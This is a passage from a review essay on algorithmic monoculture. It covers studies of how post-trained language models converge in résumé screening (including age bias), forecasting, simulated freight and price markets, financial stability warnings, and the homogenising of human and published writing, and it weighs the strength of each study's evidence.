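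The form of the question also has a large effect. When Bone and colleagues asked the models to rate a single applicant from 1 to 10, exclusion rates across demographic groups were 0.4% to 0.9% for the base models and 47% to 55% for the post-trained ones. The direction matches the main experiment and held under other reasonable definitions of exclusion. But the 17.3% is not an estimate of how many people would be shut out of a real labor market, because all ten models judged the same contest between the same two people, whereas a real job seeker faces different competitors at each firm.

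### Fewer callbacks for older applicants

The clearest demographic change was in age. Post-training lowered the chance that a model would choose an older applicant over the competitor by 3.6 percentage points, relative to younger applicants. The base models already had a small bias of about 2 points against older applicants. Eight of the ten models shifted against older applicants, and IBM's Granite 4 shifted the most, from no measurable bias to 10 points. Falcon H1 and Qwen 3.5 shifted slightly the other way.

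Changes by race and gender were less consistent. Post-trained models chose Black and female applicants slightly more often than base models did, but Gemma 3 and Granite 4 accounted for almost all of the change by race, and Nemotron Nano 3 for about half of the change by gender.

The shared shift against older people led post-trained models to exclude older applicants more often (20.1%) than younger ones (14.5%). Across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, exclusion rates ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% for the base models and from 12.2% to 21.7% for the post-trained models. The gap between the highest and lowest rates therefore grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio of the highest to the lowest fell from almost three to less than two.

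Age bias can explain only a small part of the overall rise in the exclusion rate. Even among younger applicants, whom the bias favors, the post-trained models' rate was far above the base models' average of 5.6%.

The models may have favored younger applicants because of their age or because of their apparent ability. The altered profiles kept the same job title and skills, so a later graduation year suggested that the applicant had reached the same position sooner. Either way, an older applicant would lose interviews, and would lose them at many firms if those firms used similar models.

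### The stage of training responsible

Bone and colleagues could examine the separate stages only for Olmo. The table shows how much less often each version chose older applicants, other things being equal.

| Version of Olmo | Change in callbacks for older applicants |
|---|---|
| Base model | −5.1 points |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −10.1 points |
| After preference tuning | −9.4 points |
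| After reinforcement learning | −9.3 points |

Supervised fine-tuning roughly doubled the bias, and preference tuning slightly reduced it. Supervised fine-tuning also did the most to make the model's choices follow applicants' qualifications. Qualifications explained 4 percentage points more of the variation in those choices after that stage, and another 1.6 after preference tuning.

Bone and colleagues therefore name supervised fine-tuning as the most likely source of the age bias, but warn against concluding much from a single model. This fits earlier findings on Olmo 3, where supervised fine-tuning also caused most of the loss of variety in one line of models and most of the shift toward reassuring advice. Preference tuning may still have contributed, because some of the sample answers used for fine-tuning may come from models that had already been preference-tuned.

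### Better selection and its limits

The case for post-trained models is that choosing by qualifications benefits employers and strong applicants. If ten employers all reject an applicant for lacking a necessary skill, their agreement isn't evidence of a mistake. In that case, post-training might have replaced ten nearly arbitrary judgments with ten better ones.

The strength of this defense depends on how well the models recognize qualifications. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) tested models on pairs of résumés in which one applicant was better qualified by design. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better-qualified applicant in 96% of pairs that differed in relevant qualifications. The models had more trouble when the two résumés were nearly alike, which is probably common among applicants for the same job. In such cases, a small shared preference for recent graduates could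 decide the outcome at many firms.

In Bone and colleagues' data, the measured qualifications explain only about a sixth of the variation in the post-trained models' choices. The rest may include sound judgments that embedding similarity misses, shared errors and chance. There is no way to separate these, because nobody knows which of the artificial applicants would have done the job better. So it is reasonable to conclude that post-training made the models both more responsive to skills and more alike, but not that the greater responsiveness fully explains the greater similarity.

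Employers' procedures could make decisions less uniform than these experiments suggest. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested four language models as résumé screeners. All four chose the stronger of two résumés significantly more often when it came second. When the stronger résumé came first, two of the models picked the weaker one more than half of the time. Bone and colleagues balanced the order to remove this effect, but an employer might not. Two firms that used the same model but listed applicants in different orders could interview different people.

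The models' numerical scores also had different meanings. The passing score that best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions was 53 for one model and 73 for another. Firms that used the same passing score with different models would therefore interview different numbers of people. These differences might help some applicants whom every model underrates, but almost at random, and they would make decisions about other applicants worse.

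### Comparison with the theory's predictions

The theory predicts that employers with shared components will reject the same people more often than equally accurate employers without them. Results from all three studies point in that direction, but none includes the right comparison group. The pymetrics applicants differed in quality, unlike the fictitious applicants used for comparison. Kim and colleagues compared language models with random rankings, which have no accuracy. Bone and colleagues compared post-trained models with base models that were worse at the task. The higher agreement in each study could therefore reflect real differences between applicants or greater accuracy, rather than shared components.

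The prediction that extra applications help less when firms share a model is better supported. In Kim and colleagues' market, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one when rankings were random, but only about twice as likely when all firms used the same model. The pymetrics simulation, where applicants needed 25 applications instead of 10, also supports the prediction.

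In the simplest version of the theory, extra applications shouldn't help if every firm ranks applicants the same way. They probably helped in the simulation because each applicant applied to only some of the firms, so one more application could reach a job with weaker competition. This advantage doesn't depend on the firms judging the applicant differently, and it would exist in real labor markets too.

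Only Kim and colleagues could test whether firms hire worse people, and their answer depends on how accurate the models are. The other two studies have no data on how well anyone would perform in a job.

None of the studies tests Hedden and Raghavan's main reply, that monoculture changes who is out of work but not how many people are. Kim and colleagues fixed the number of jobs, the pymetrics records stop before anyone is hired, and Bone and colleagues' models only choose whom to interview. An employer could supply part of the missing evidence by interviewing a random sample of the applicants whom several models all reject, and hiring those who do well. If those hires performed as well as other new employees, the models would all have been wrong to reject them.

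## Forecasts and markets: what happens when many participants consult similar models

Forecasts are easier to check than hiring decisions because the predicted event eventually happens or doesn't. In markets, forecasts and choices also change the prices everyone faces next, which can correct a shared error or reinforce it.

### Correlated errors on Metaculus questions

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. The questions had been settled between 2019 and 2025. Each model gave one probability per question, based on the question's title and background description. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecast of 70% therefore has an error of −0.3 if the event happens and 0.7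 if it doesn't.

The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and the average for the three pairs was 0.77. The three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters by the formula for effective advisers (Spiro gives 1.3). Some outcomes may have been in the models' training text, but when Spiro removed 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence, the average correlation was 0.78.

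But as with the résumé scores, a shared benchmark can inflate this correlation, because each forecaster's error is measured against the same outcome. Suppose two people forecast coin tosses, and each independently picks 30% or 70% at random as the chance of heads. Both forecasts are too low whenever the coin lands heads and too high whenever it lands tails. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each person's forecasts have a variance of 0.04, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.29, or about 0.86.

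Spiro compares the models' error correlation of 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found for people, but does not compute the correlation for people on the Metaculus questions. That correlation would be a fairer benchmark because individual forecasters' errors, like the models' errors, would include the shared outcomes.

The average errors are better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes by 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. The average of the three forecasts would still have been about 11 points too high.

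### Do the errors reach human forecasts?

How much correlated models harm a crowd depends on transmission, meaning how far people move their own forecasts toward the models'.

Suppose 100 people make independent forecasts with a typical error of 20 points. Averaging their forecasts reduces the error to 2 points. Now suppose each person moves 30% of the way toward the same model's forecast, which also has a typical error of 20 points, independent of theirs. Each person's error falls to about 15 points, but the error of the average rises to about 6, because everyone now shares part of the model's error and averaging can't cancel it. Each forecaster has a reason to consult the model, even though the average gets worse when everyone does. Firms face a similar problem in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of hiring.

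To measure transmission, Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022. For each one, Spiro compared the last community forecast before November 2022 with the first one after the start of February 2023. The forecasts had moved toward the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But people and models could both have been moving toward the truth as news came in, so Spiro fitted the equation

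change in community forecast = a + b × (outcome − earlier forecast) + c × (model forecast − earlier forecast).

The coefficient c measures movement toward the models beyond movement toward the truth. The estimate was 0.023, or 2.3% of the distance, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.027 to 0.073. In the example with 100 people, moving 2.3% of the way would leave the crowd's error at about 2.0 points, and moving 7.3% would raise it to about 2.4.

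The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the estimate. It covered only ChatGPT's first two months, before GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Metaculus forecasters are experienced, and in this study the community forecasts were much more accurate than the models', so the forecasters had little reason to defer to the models. The result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary users or people who consult newer and better models.

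Spiro also compared the biases of people and models across five topics. Before ChatGPT's launch, their biases had a correlation of 0.87, which Spiro takes as a sign that models learned existing human biases. After the launch, the correlation was −0.28, whereas it would be positive if people were adopting the models' biases. But one topic had only six questions after the launch, and the change in correlation was not statistically significant. Events that surprised everyone could also explain the earlier correlation, because they would make people and models look biased in the same direction.

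### Games that reward different answers

Participants in a market can often gain by avoiding what everyone else is doing. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether models can do this. They gave 16 models and 301 people in the United States 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a color. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others had to match an unseen partner's answer or give a different one. People could earn a $1 bonus, while the models' prompts only mentioned a reward.

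The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models responded to the incentive to differ, but two copies of one model still gave the same answer about seven times as often as two people did. Google's Gemma 3 raises the models' average agreement rate, because its copies agreed 93% of the time even when they were supposed to differ. Without Gemma 3, the average would be about 23%. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed only 11% of the time.

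Copies of a model have trouble giving different answers because they tend to reason in the same way. If both reject the obvious city and look for an obscure one, they may choose the same one. The models' written reasoning often described this strategy. The models could produce other valid answers, since agreement between copies fell to 12% when the researchers had each model list up to 100 of them and then pick one at random.

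All valid answers in these games are equally good, so participants lose nothing by choosing an unusual one. In most markets, however, some options are better than others, so buyers have to weigh quality against crowding.

### A simulated freight market

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a market with this trade-off. Fifty companies with goods to ship, each represented by a language model, chose among 20 trucking companies every day for 30 days. Most runs used GPT-5.4 mini, and others used Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash.

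Each shipper had one load a day and a fixed priority, such as low cost or reliability. In the main version, the model was given every carrier's price, customer rating, size and specialty, and ranked its top three. The load went to the first of these with enough room left that day, and did not ship if all three were full. The carriers' total capacity was 30% above expected demand. Carriers that turned loads away raised their prices, up to a cap, and reviews from completed shipments updated each carrier's rating.

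On the first day, the most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. The three most popular together received 79% on average. Each run had a new set of carriers and a different favorite, but GPT, Claude and Gemini had the same favorite when given the same set. In one run, the favorite was the cheapest of the highly reliable established carriers, which was a sensible choice for any single shipper, but one carrier could not serve most of the market.

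The pile-up then partly dispersed. By the end of the month, the top three carriers' share of recent first choices had fallen to 42%, compared with 18% under random choice. In one run, the original favorite's share dropped from 74% to about 12%, while its price rose to the cap. Carriers that had started with no reviews picked up some of the displaced loads and built up ratings. The correction left shippers worse off, as the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 units and their average net benefit per load halved.

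Ezaki and colleagues made prices adjust more slowly to find out what caused the dispersal. On the second day, the favorite kept 41% of first choices when prices adjusted most slowly, compared with 23% at the normal speed. By day 30, its share was 15–17% at every speed. Limited capacity therefore caused most of the dispersal, and prices determined how quickly it happened.

Ratings had no detectable effect on the top three carriers' final share, which was 46% with live ratings, 43% with ratings frozen at their starting values, and 46% when shippers saw each carrier's true reliability. With ten runs of each version, the study could have missed differences of less than about 10 percentage points. Reliability also had no effect on deliveries in the simulation, so shippers lost nothing by ignoring it. Ratings could matter more in a market where unreliable carriers lose goods.

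The models behaved differently after the first day. When shippers saw all 20 carriers, the top three carriers ended with 43% of first choices under GPT and 51% under Gemini. Under Claude, their share stayed between 25% and 31% however many carriers shippers saw. Two models can therefore favor the same carrier but differ in how readily they switch to another. Concentration was also low under GPT when each shipper saw a random list of ten or fewer carriers, largely because the lists differed between shippers.

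Showing each carrier's remaining capacity for the day reduced the top three carriers' final share from 46% to 29% and roughly doubled shippers' net benefit. When the shippers were divided among GPT, Claude and Gemini, the top three's share was 41%, which was not a statistically significant reduction.

Ezaki and colleagues describe the first-day agreement as an upper bound, because all 50 shippers used the same prompt template. Crowding can also occur without a language model. When every shipper applied one fixed scoring formula to all 20 carriers, the market did far worse, and shippers found trucks for only 23% of loads. The study had no human shippers for comparison, so it cannot show whether replacing people with models would increase crowding.

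### Forecasts that move the price

Crowding in the freight market punished shippers for agreeing. In other markets, agreement can be self-confirming. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, compared the two situations by repeating an earlier laboratory experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in place of people. Groups of six forecast a price for 50 rounds and earned more the closer they came. Their average forecast, A, determined the price, apart from a small random amount:

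- positive feedback: price = (20/21) × (A + 3)
- negative feedback: price = (20/21) × (123 − A)

With positive feedback, as in a stock market, people who expect a higher price buy and push the price up. With negative feedback, as in a crop market, farmers who expect a high price grow more, which lowers the price. In both versions, a forecast of 60 produces a price of 60.

Suppose all six participants wrongly forecast 70. With positive feedback, the price is about 69.5, so everyone earns nearly the maximum and has little reason to change. With negative feedback, the price is about 50.5, so everyone earns nothing and sees the mistake at once. Shared errors are therefore most persistent when acting on a forecast moves the price toward it. If three participants instead forecast 70 and three forecast 50, the average is 60 and the price is correct in both markets.

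With positive feedback, GPT-3.5 produced large, slow price swings that resembled bubbles, while GPT-4's prices usually settled slightly above 60. Human groups showed both patterns. With negative feedback, people reached the right price within about 10 rounds, GPT-4 within 10 to 15, and GPT-3.5 after about 25. Both models used a narrower range of forecasting strategies than people did, but GPT-4 still produced steadier prices than some of the human groups, so low variety alone doesn't determine whether a market becomes unstable.

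Randomness in the models' answers may have helped end one of GPT-3.5's bubbles. The price stopped rising after one of the six forecasters lowered its forecast by 2.5, even though it still predicted an increase in its written explanation. Both models, which the researchers ran in early 2024, are long out of date, but the effect of the feedback rules does not depend on the model.

### Warnings about correlated trading

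Financial regulators worry about positive feedback in a crisis, when sales push prices down and falling prices lead others to sell. If many firms use similar models, the models might all recommend selling at once. The Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability warned in a June speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), that AI agents with similar reactions "could amplify volatility in stress". An agent here is a model that can carry out a series of actions by itself.

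The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 26, 2026) raises concerns about interactions between multiple AI agents and the financial system's reliance on common technologies. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank believes agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each agent works as intended. The Bank considers the current use of agents in the most critical financial functions to be limited.

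About 100 firms completed a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Of these firms, 80% used AI agents to support human decisions, but only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected to let agents execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own.

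Human approval does not remove the risk if traders at different firms receive the same analysis and act on it. It is unclear how often traders would act on a model's analysis, and the Metaculus study could not establish this even for forecasters.

The official warnings describe what could happen, and the events cited so far support them only indirectly. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

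The clearest recent case of similar strategies moving a market involved hedge funds. According to the Bank's November report, funds cutting back their borrowing contributed to a rise in French government bond yields, and many such funds follow similar strategies across countries. The effects on other markets were limited. The episode supports the idea that similar positions can amplify a price move, but the report does not attribute it to AI. Ballestero and colleagues cite a 2026 working paper by Cao, Wang and Yang as field evidence that access to generative AI has led to algorithmic monoculture in cryptocurrency markets, though evidence of similar trading does not show that it caused a crisis.

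International guidance so far deals mostly with individual firms. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation across countries, has drawn up 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly, in areas such as management oversight and testing. A firm could follow all of them without knowing whether its competitors' systems would sell at the same time as its own.

The Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank have joined a project at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization of central banks, to study that possibility. Language models will manage portfolios in a simulated market (BIS, 2026). According to *Project Logos*, BIS's summary of the plans, the researchers will compare the models with traders that follow simple rules, look for the causes of correlated behavior, and examine whether it amplifies stress.

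Simulations can show whether a market rule dampens or amplifies a shared reaction, because researchers can repeat a shock and change one feature at a time, as Ezaki and colleagues did with the speed of prices. But the results depend on how researchers set up the agents. GPT-4's price forecasts, for example, did not settle when its memory held only its most recent answer. Firms give their systems different data, instructions and loss limits, so a simulation cannot show how similarly deployed systems react.

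Regulators could check whether firms that used the same model sold together more often than firms with similar holdings that used different models. They would need trading records that identify which orders came from a model or followed its advice, and which model it was.

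## Writing: experiments with people and changes in published text

A model's influence is easier to detect in writing than in trading, where records seldom show whether a model affected an order. Software can record which words a person typed and which came from a model, so experiments can measure how much of the model's text people adopt and how much more alike their writing becomes.

### Essays written with a base model and with a tuned one

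*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) provides the most direct evidence that post-training affects human writing. Padmakumar and He hired 38 experienced writers, who wrote 300 short essays on ten questions from a *New York Times* series for students. They wrote 100 essays without help, 100 with suggestions available from GPT-3, a base model, and 100 with suggestions available from InstructGPT, a model tuned on human feedback.

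When a writer pressed a key, the editor offered five ways to continue the text. Writers had to request suggestions at least five times per essay but could reject all of them. They accepted a suggestion about 70% of the time, and each model supplied roughly a third of the final text.

Padmakumar and He then had another model summarize each essay as a list of key points. They measured how much the wording of these lists overlapped between essays on the same question, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also grouped similar points and counted how many distinct points remained.

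| Help available | Average overlap between essays | Distinct key points, as a share of all key points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.154 | 79% |
| GPT-3 (base model) | 0.158 | 78% |
| InstructGPT (tuned model) | 0.166 | 74% |

Overlap was 8% higher with InstructGPT than without help, a statistically significant difference. With GPT-3 the rise was about a third as large and could have been chance. Essays written with InstructGPT had the lowest share of distinct points at every similarity threshold the researchers tried for counting two points as the same.

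The extra similarity came from the model's own text. InstructGPT's five suggestions overlapped with one another almost twice as much as GPT-3's did. The passages people typed themselves repeated phrases no more often than unaided essays, and the points people made themselves were about equally varied with either model. Some of the repetition was fairly harmless, since InstructGPT often reused the wording of the question, as in "selfish to pursue risky sports".

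These effects are small, and the evidence for them is limited. Many of the 300 essays came from the same people, but the statistical tests treated each essay as independent. When the researchers tested the ten questions separately, the key points were significantly more alike in InstructGPT essays than in unaided essays for only about half of the questions. InstructGPT had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment compares a base model with a post-trained one and can't isolate the effect of preference tuning. In Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning often narrowed the model's output more than preference tuning did.

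The effect could be larger in ordinary use today. The participants wrote two-thirds of each essay themselves, and each suggestion was at most about 20 words long. A person who asks a chatbot for a complete draft may contribute much less.

### Better stories that are more alike

Writers may accept more uniform text because it improves their own work. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested this with 293 people in the United Kingdom. Each wrote an eight-sentence story for young readers about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group had no help, another could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. The ideas were three sentences long, and participants couldn't copy and paste them. Almost nine in ten of those who could ask for an idea did.

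A separate group of 600 people rated the stories for novelty and usefulness without knowing which writers had access to AI. Usefulness meant how suitable a story was for its audience and for publication. The table shows the changes relative to stories by writers without AI.

| Measure | One idea available | Up to five ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
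| Similarity to the group's other stories (scale of 0 to 100) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

Doshi and Hauser computed the embedding similarity between each story and the average of the others in its group, and multiplied it by 100. Among the unaided stories, the most and least typical differed by 8.10 points. Increases of 0.87 and 0.72 points are 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. The 10.7% figure does not mean that the stories were 10.7% more similar, or that a tenth of each story was the same. Because the range depends on the two most extreme stories, a single very odd one would have made both percentages smaller.

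The gains went mainly to people who scored low on a separate creativity test. With up to five ideas available, raters found their stories up to 26.6% better written. The most creative writers gained almost nothing but asked for ideas about as often as everyone else, so they did not preserve variety by writing without them.

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each person benefits from an action that leaves the group worse off when everyone takes it. Suppose AI ideas add 0.3 points to a story's rating, but readers tire of similar stories. This lowers every story's rating by 0.4 points if all writers use AI, and by proportionally less if only some do. Each writer then gains almost 0.3 points by using AI, whatever the others do. But if all of them use it, every story is rated 0.1 points lower than if none did. Firms that adopt a shared hiring algorithm can face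 the same kind of dilemma.

The experiment supports only part of this argument. The gain of 0.3 points is close to the measured gain in novelty when writers could use up to five AI ideas, 0.31 on a nine-point scale. The loss of 0.4 points is invented, because nobody measured how much readers mind the similarity. Each rater read only six stories, two on each topic, so they had little chance to tire of a repeated plot. The AI-assisted stories might be better for someone who reads a few stories a year but not for an editor who reads hundreds.

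Doshi, Hauser and their co-authors describe the same pattern beyond adventure stories in *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). In several experiments, including caption contests and collaborative storytelling, AI improved individual work but made the collection less varied.

Newer models have long since replaced GPT-3, InstructGPT and GPT-4, and it is hard to predict how the effect has changed. If individual models keep getting more repetitive while competing models become less similar to each other, as in Qiu and colleagues' comparison, users of the same chatbot could become more alike and users of competing chatbots less alike.

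### Indian and American writers

Texts can also become more similar because one group's writing moves toward another's. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favorite food, a public figure, and a festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About half the participants received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

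The average embedding similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. Texts from the same country also became more alike, but by less.

Agarwal and colleagues measured the direction of the change by comparing texts written with suggestions in one country to texts written without them in the other. Suggestions moved Indian writing toward unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing toward unaided Indian writing by 0.12. They attribute the difference to the model's Western leanings. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favorite food and Christmas for a festival, even for participants in India.

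Another cause could be that Indian participants used the model more. Its suggestions made up 53% of their text, compared with 42% for Americans. If both groups' writing moves toward the model's, the group that accepts more of its text will move further. The researchers also didn't test whether 0.22 and 0.12 differ by more than chance. Their tests treated thousands of pairs of texts as separate observations, but only 118 people wrote those texts, so the results are less certain than the reported significance implies.

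The emails provide the best evidence that style changed as well as subject matter, because they contained few references to food or festivals. A simple program correctly classified emails as Indian or American 82.9% of the time when people wrote alone, but only 60% of the time when they had suggestions. Always guessing the more common nationality would have been right about 55% of the time. The sample for this task was small, with one email per person.

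Evidence that people changed what they wrote about is weaker. Three Indian participants with suggestions chose sushi as a favorite food, and none without suggestions did. The share who wrote about an Indian public figure was 54% without suggestions and 44% with them, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of 24 and 36. The model did adapt once a writer had supplied some Indian context. But even when people chose an Indian subject, the text could become more generic. In an example from the paper, an unaided account of the festival of Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while an assisted one described family gatherings, gifts and happiness.

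### The pooled estimate

The best overall estimate comes from *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), a review that pools 61 results from 19 studies of people who did creative work with AI. It uses a method suited to studies that each contribute several results. AI use made the work more alike by a small but statistically significant amount. The finding held up under alternative analyses, and journals' tendency to publish positive results did not explain it.

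A conference version of the review, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the effect at 0.334 standard deviations. Suppose researchers score each piece of work by its similarity to the rest of its group, and the scores follow normal distributions with the same spread. A randomly chosen AI-assisted piece would then score higher than a randomly chosen unaided piece about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. A reader comparing two pieces would be unlikely to notice this difference, but it matters mainly because so many people use the same few products.

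The effect was stronger when the task limited what ideas could be about than when it allowed almost any idea. One plausible reason is that a model has fewer different suggestions to make for a narrow brief, so more people receive the same one. If so, requests for names for a new brand of oat milk would produce more overlap than open-ended requests for something imaginative. Much professional writing has a narrow brief, so the pooled average may understate the effect there.

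The pooled estimate measures the effect of AI assistance in general, not of preference tuning. To separate the two, more experiments would need to include a group that writes with a base model, as Padmakumar and He's did. In that experiment, writing with GPT-3 had no clear effect on similarity, so help from a language model doesn't always make people's work more alike.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 students through a seven-day experiment and surveyed them again 30 days later. The boost to creativity disappeared without ChatGPT, but the ideas of students who had used it remained more alike. Padmakumar and He, by contrast, found that the parts people typed themselves were unaffected. Repeated use over several days may teach people habits that writing a single essay doesn't. With 61 students, the finding needs repeating, and De Rooij and Biskjaer conclude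 only that the effect "may persist" after people stop using AI.

They also examined studies of real-world changes that researchers did not control. According to PsyPost, these also showed a small but significant loss of variety, so the effect is probably not just a product of artificial tasks.

### Shared words in the news

Published text shows what happens when people decide for themselves whether to use a model. But researchers usually don't know which texts people wrote with a model's help, so they look for words that models use more often than people do.

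In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) cut news sentences from 2020–2021 in half and had GPT-4.1 mini complete them. He then compared up to 100,000 completions per language with the original endings to find words the model overused. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's completions and 16 of the original endings. Verbs with this meaning were among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, and words for "importance" in 20. A model may thus have the same word preferences in many languages.

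Juzek then counted how often each language's 20 most overused words appeared in actual news before and after ChatGPT's release. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their frequency rose by 15.1% on average. The frequency of comparison words, which the model used about as often as people did, fell by 4.5%.

The changes behind the average varied widely between languages. The words became 70.8% more common in German and 25.5% more common in English, but 33.2% less common in Persian and 29.9% less common in Japanese. All of these changes, including the declines, were statistically significant because the samples contain millions of sentences. A significant change in any one language is therefore weak evidence of AI's influence. The mix of news sites in the collection also changed from year to year, and Juzek could not correct for that.

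The pattern across languages is more convincing, because the model's favorite words did better than the comparison words in 28 of the 34 languages. If each language were equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, the favorite words would do better in 28 or more about once in 10,000 times. The pandemic dominated the news in the earlier period, so a worldwide change in the news could still have affected many languages at once. But in data from ten languages going back to 2012, a selection of AI-associated words changed only modestly before 2022 and rose faster afterwards.

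Different companies' models favor somewhat different words. GPT-4.1 mini's ranking of overused English words correlated at 0.85 with that of Anthropic's Claude Haiku, but at only 0.46 with that of Google's Gemini. The pressure on vocabulary might be weaker if writers used a wider range of models. Juzek notes that the rise in AI-favored words doesn't mean that languages or news articles are becoming more alike overall. He cites an earlier study of English news by Fitterer and colleagues, which found more AI-style words but no clear evidence of homogenization.

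### Shared words and shared ideas

The shift in vocabulary has been larger in science than in news. The Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP describes a study that found 454 words used far more often in scientific articles in 2024 than in any other year since 2010. About 190 terms had become more frequent during the pandemic, but those were mostly nouns, such as "lockdown" and "mask", because scientists had a new subject. The newer words are mostly verbs and adjectives, which suggests that scientists changed how they write more than what they write about.

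An experiment with existing text supports this reading. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compares papers on language technology from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later papers more often use elaborate words, such as "enhance" instead of "improve", and have a less varied vocabulary. The researchers then had models improve 3,000 extracts from the older papers. Because this produced similar changes, they attribute the trend to language models. LLM-assisted writing is now widespread in biomedicine, judging by the title of *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026).

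An increase in shared vocabulary doesn't show that ideas are converging. Two articles can both "underscore" a "crucial" finding and reach opposite conclusions. A scientist who writes a paper alone and then asks a chatbot to correct the English will end up with the chatbot's vocabulary but the same results. In a study described by Nature Asia, Sourati and colleagues analyzed more than 880,000 texts and had three models rewrite thousands of human texts. Rewriting reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21–50%, but 87% of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the original. Such scores can miss changes in emphasis or argument, but the results indicate that style can become much more uniform while most of the content stays the same.

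Vocabulary can also become more varied while content becomes more uniform. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends* examined essays by 372,793 applicants to four US universities. After ChatGPT's release, the essays used a more varied vocabulary, but the ideas within each essay were less varied and the essays' themes were less distinctive. The more varied wording also made the essays seem more creative. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, suggestions raised the variety of Indian participants' vocabulary to the American level, while their texts became more like everyone else's. Whether researchers find that AI makes writing more or less varied therefore depends partly on what they measure.

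Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, came closer to measuring ideas. They took 300 papers a year from each of eight fields between 2015 and 2025, and compared every paper with a sample of 3,000 from the previous five years. The fixed sample size prevents growth in the literature from producing more matches by itself. They divided the papers into passages of 160 words and looked for pairs with very similar embeddings and several terms in common. Equal lengths matter here because longer texts score as more similar. They excluded pairs of passages that shared a run of five words, so copied text didn't count, and pairs of papers that shared an author.

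In 2015–2020, an average of 0.43% of a paper's text matched an earlier passage. By 2025 the average had roughly tripled to 1.34%, and a quarter of papers had at least one match. The share rose in all eight fields and about doubled in a second database. These percentages are low partly because each paper was compared with only a small sample of earlier work.

A language model then judged which matching passages made essentially the same scientific point. It identified 155 such pairs in the six years to 2020 and 459 in the five years after, including 139 in 2025. This is evidence of repeated ideas as well as repeated style, but only for single passages. Two papers can give the same explanation of why a disease matters and then report different discoveries. The 139 pairs are also a small number among 2,400 papers from 2025.

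The rise started in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, which complicates any explanation based on chatbots. Doron-Arad and Mossel suggest that language models may have accelerated an existing trend. They did not measure model use in individual papers, so they can't test this with their data.

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) partly tests whether AI makes papers more alike, using abstracts from computer science. After ChatGPT's release, abstracts that closely resembled another paper's showed more signs of AI use. AI might have caused the similarity, or researchers in crowded fields might use more AI. To separate these explanations, the study measured how close papers from 2023 were to papers from 2022 and to each other. Papers with high and low AI use were about equally close to the 2022 papers, so the heavy users did not seem to work in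 more crowded areas to begin with. But the heavy users' papers were noticeably closer to others from 2023. This favors the view that AI increased the similarity, although heavy users might also have been quicker to take up the same new topics that year.

### Thought and collective intelligence

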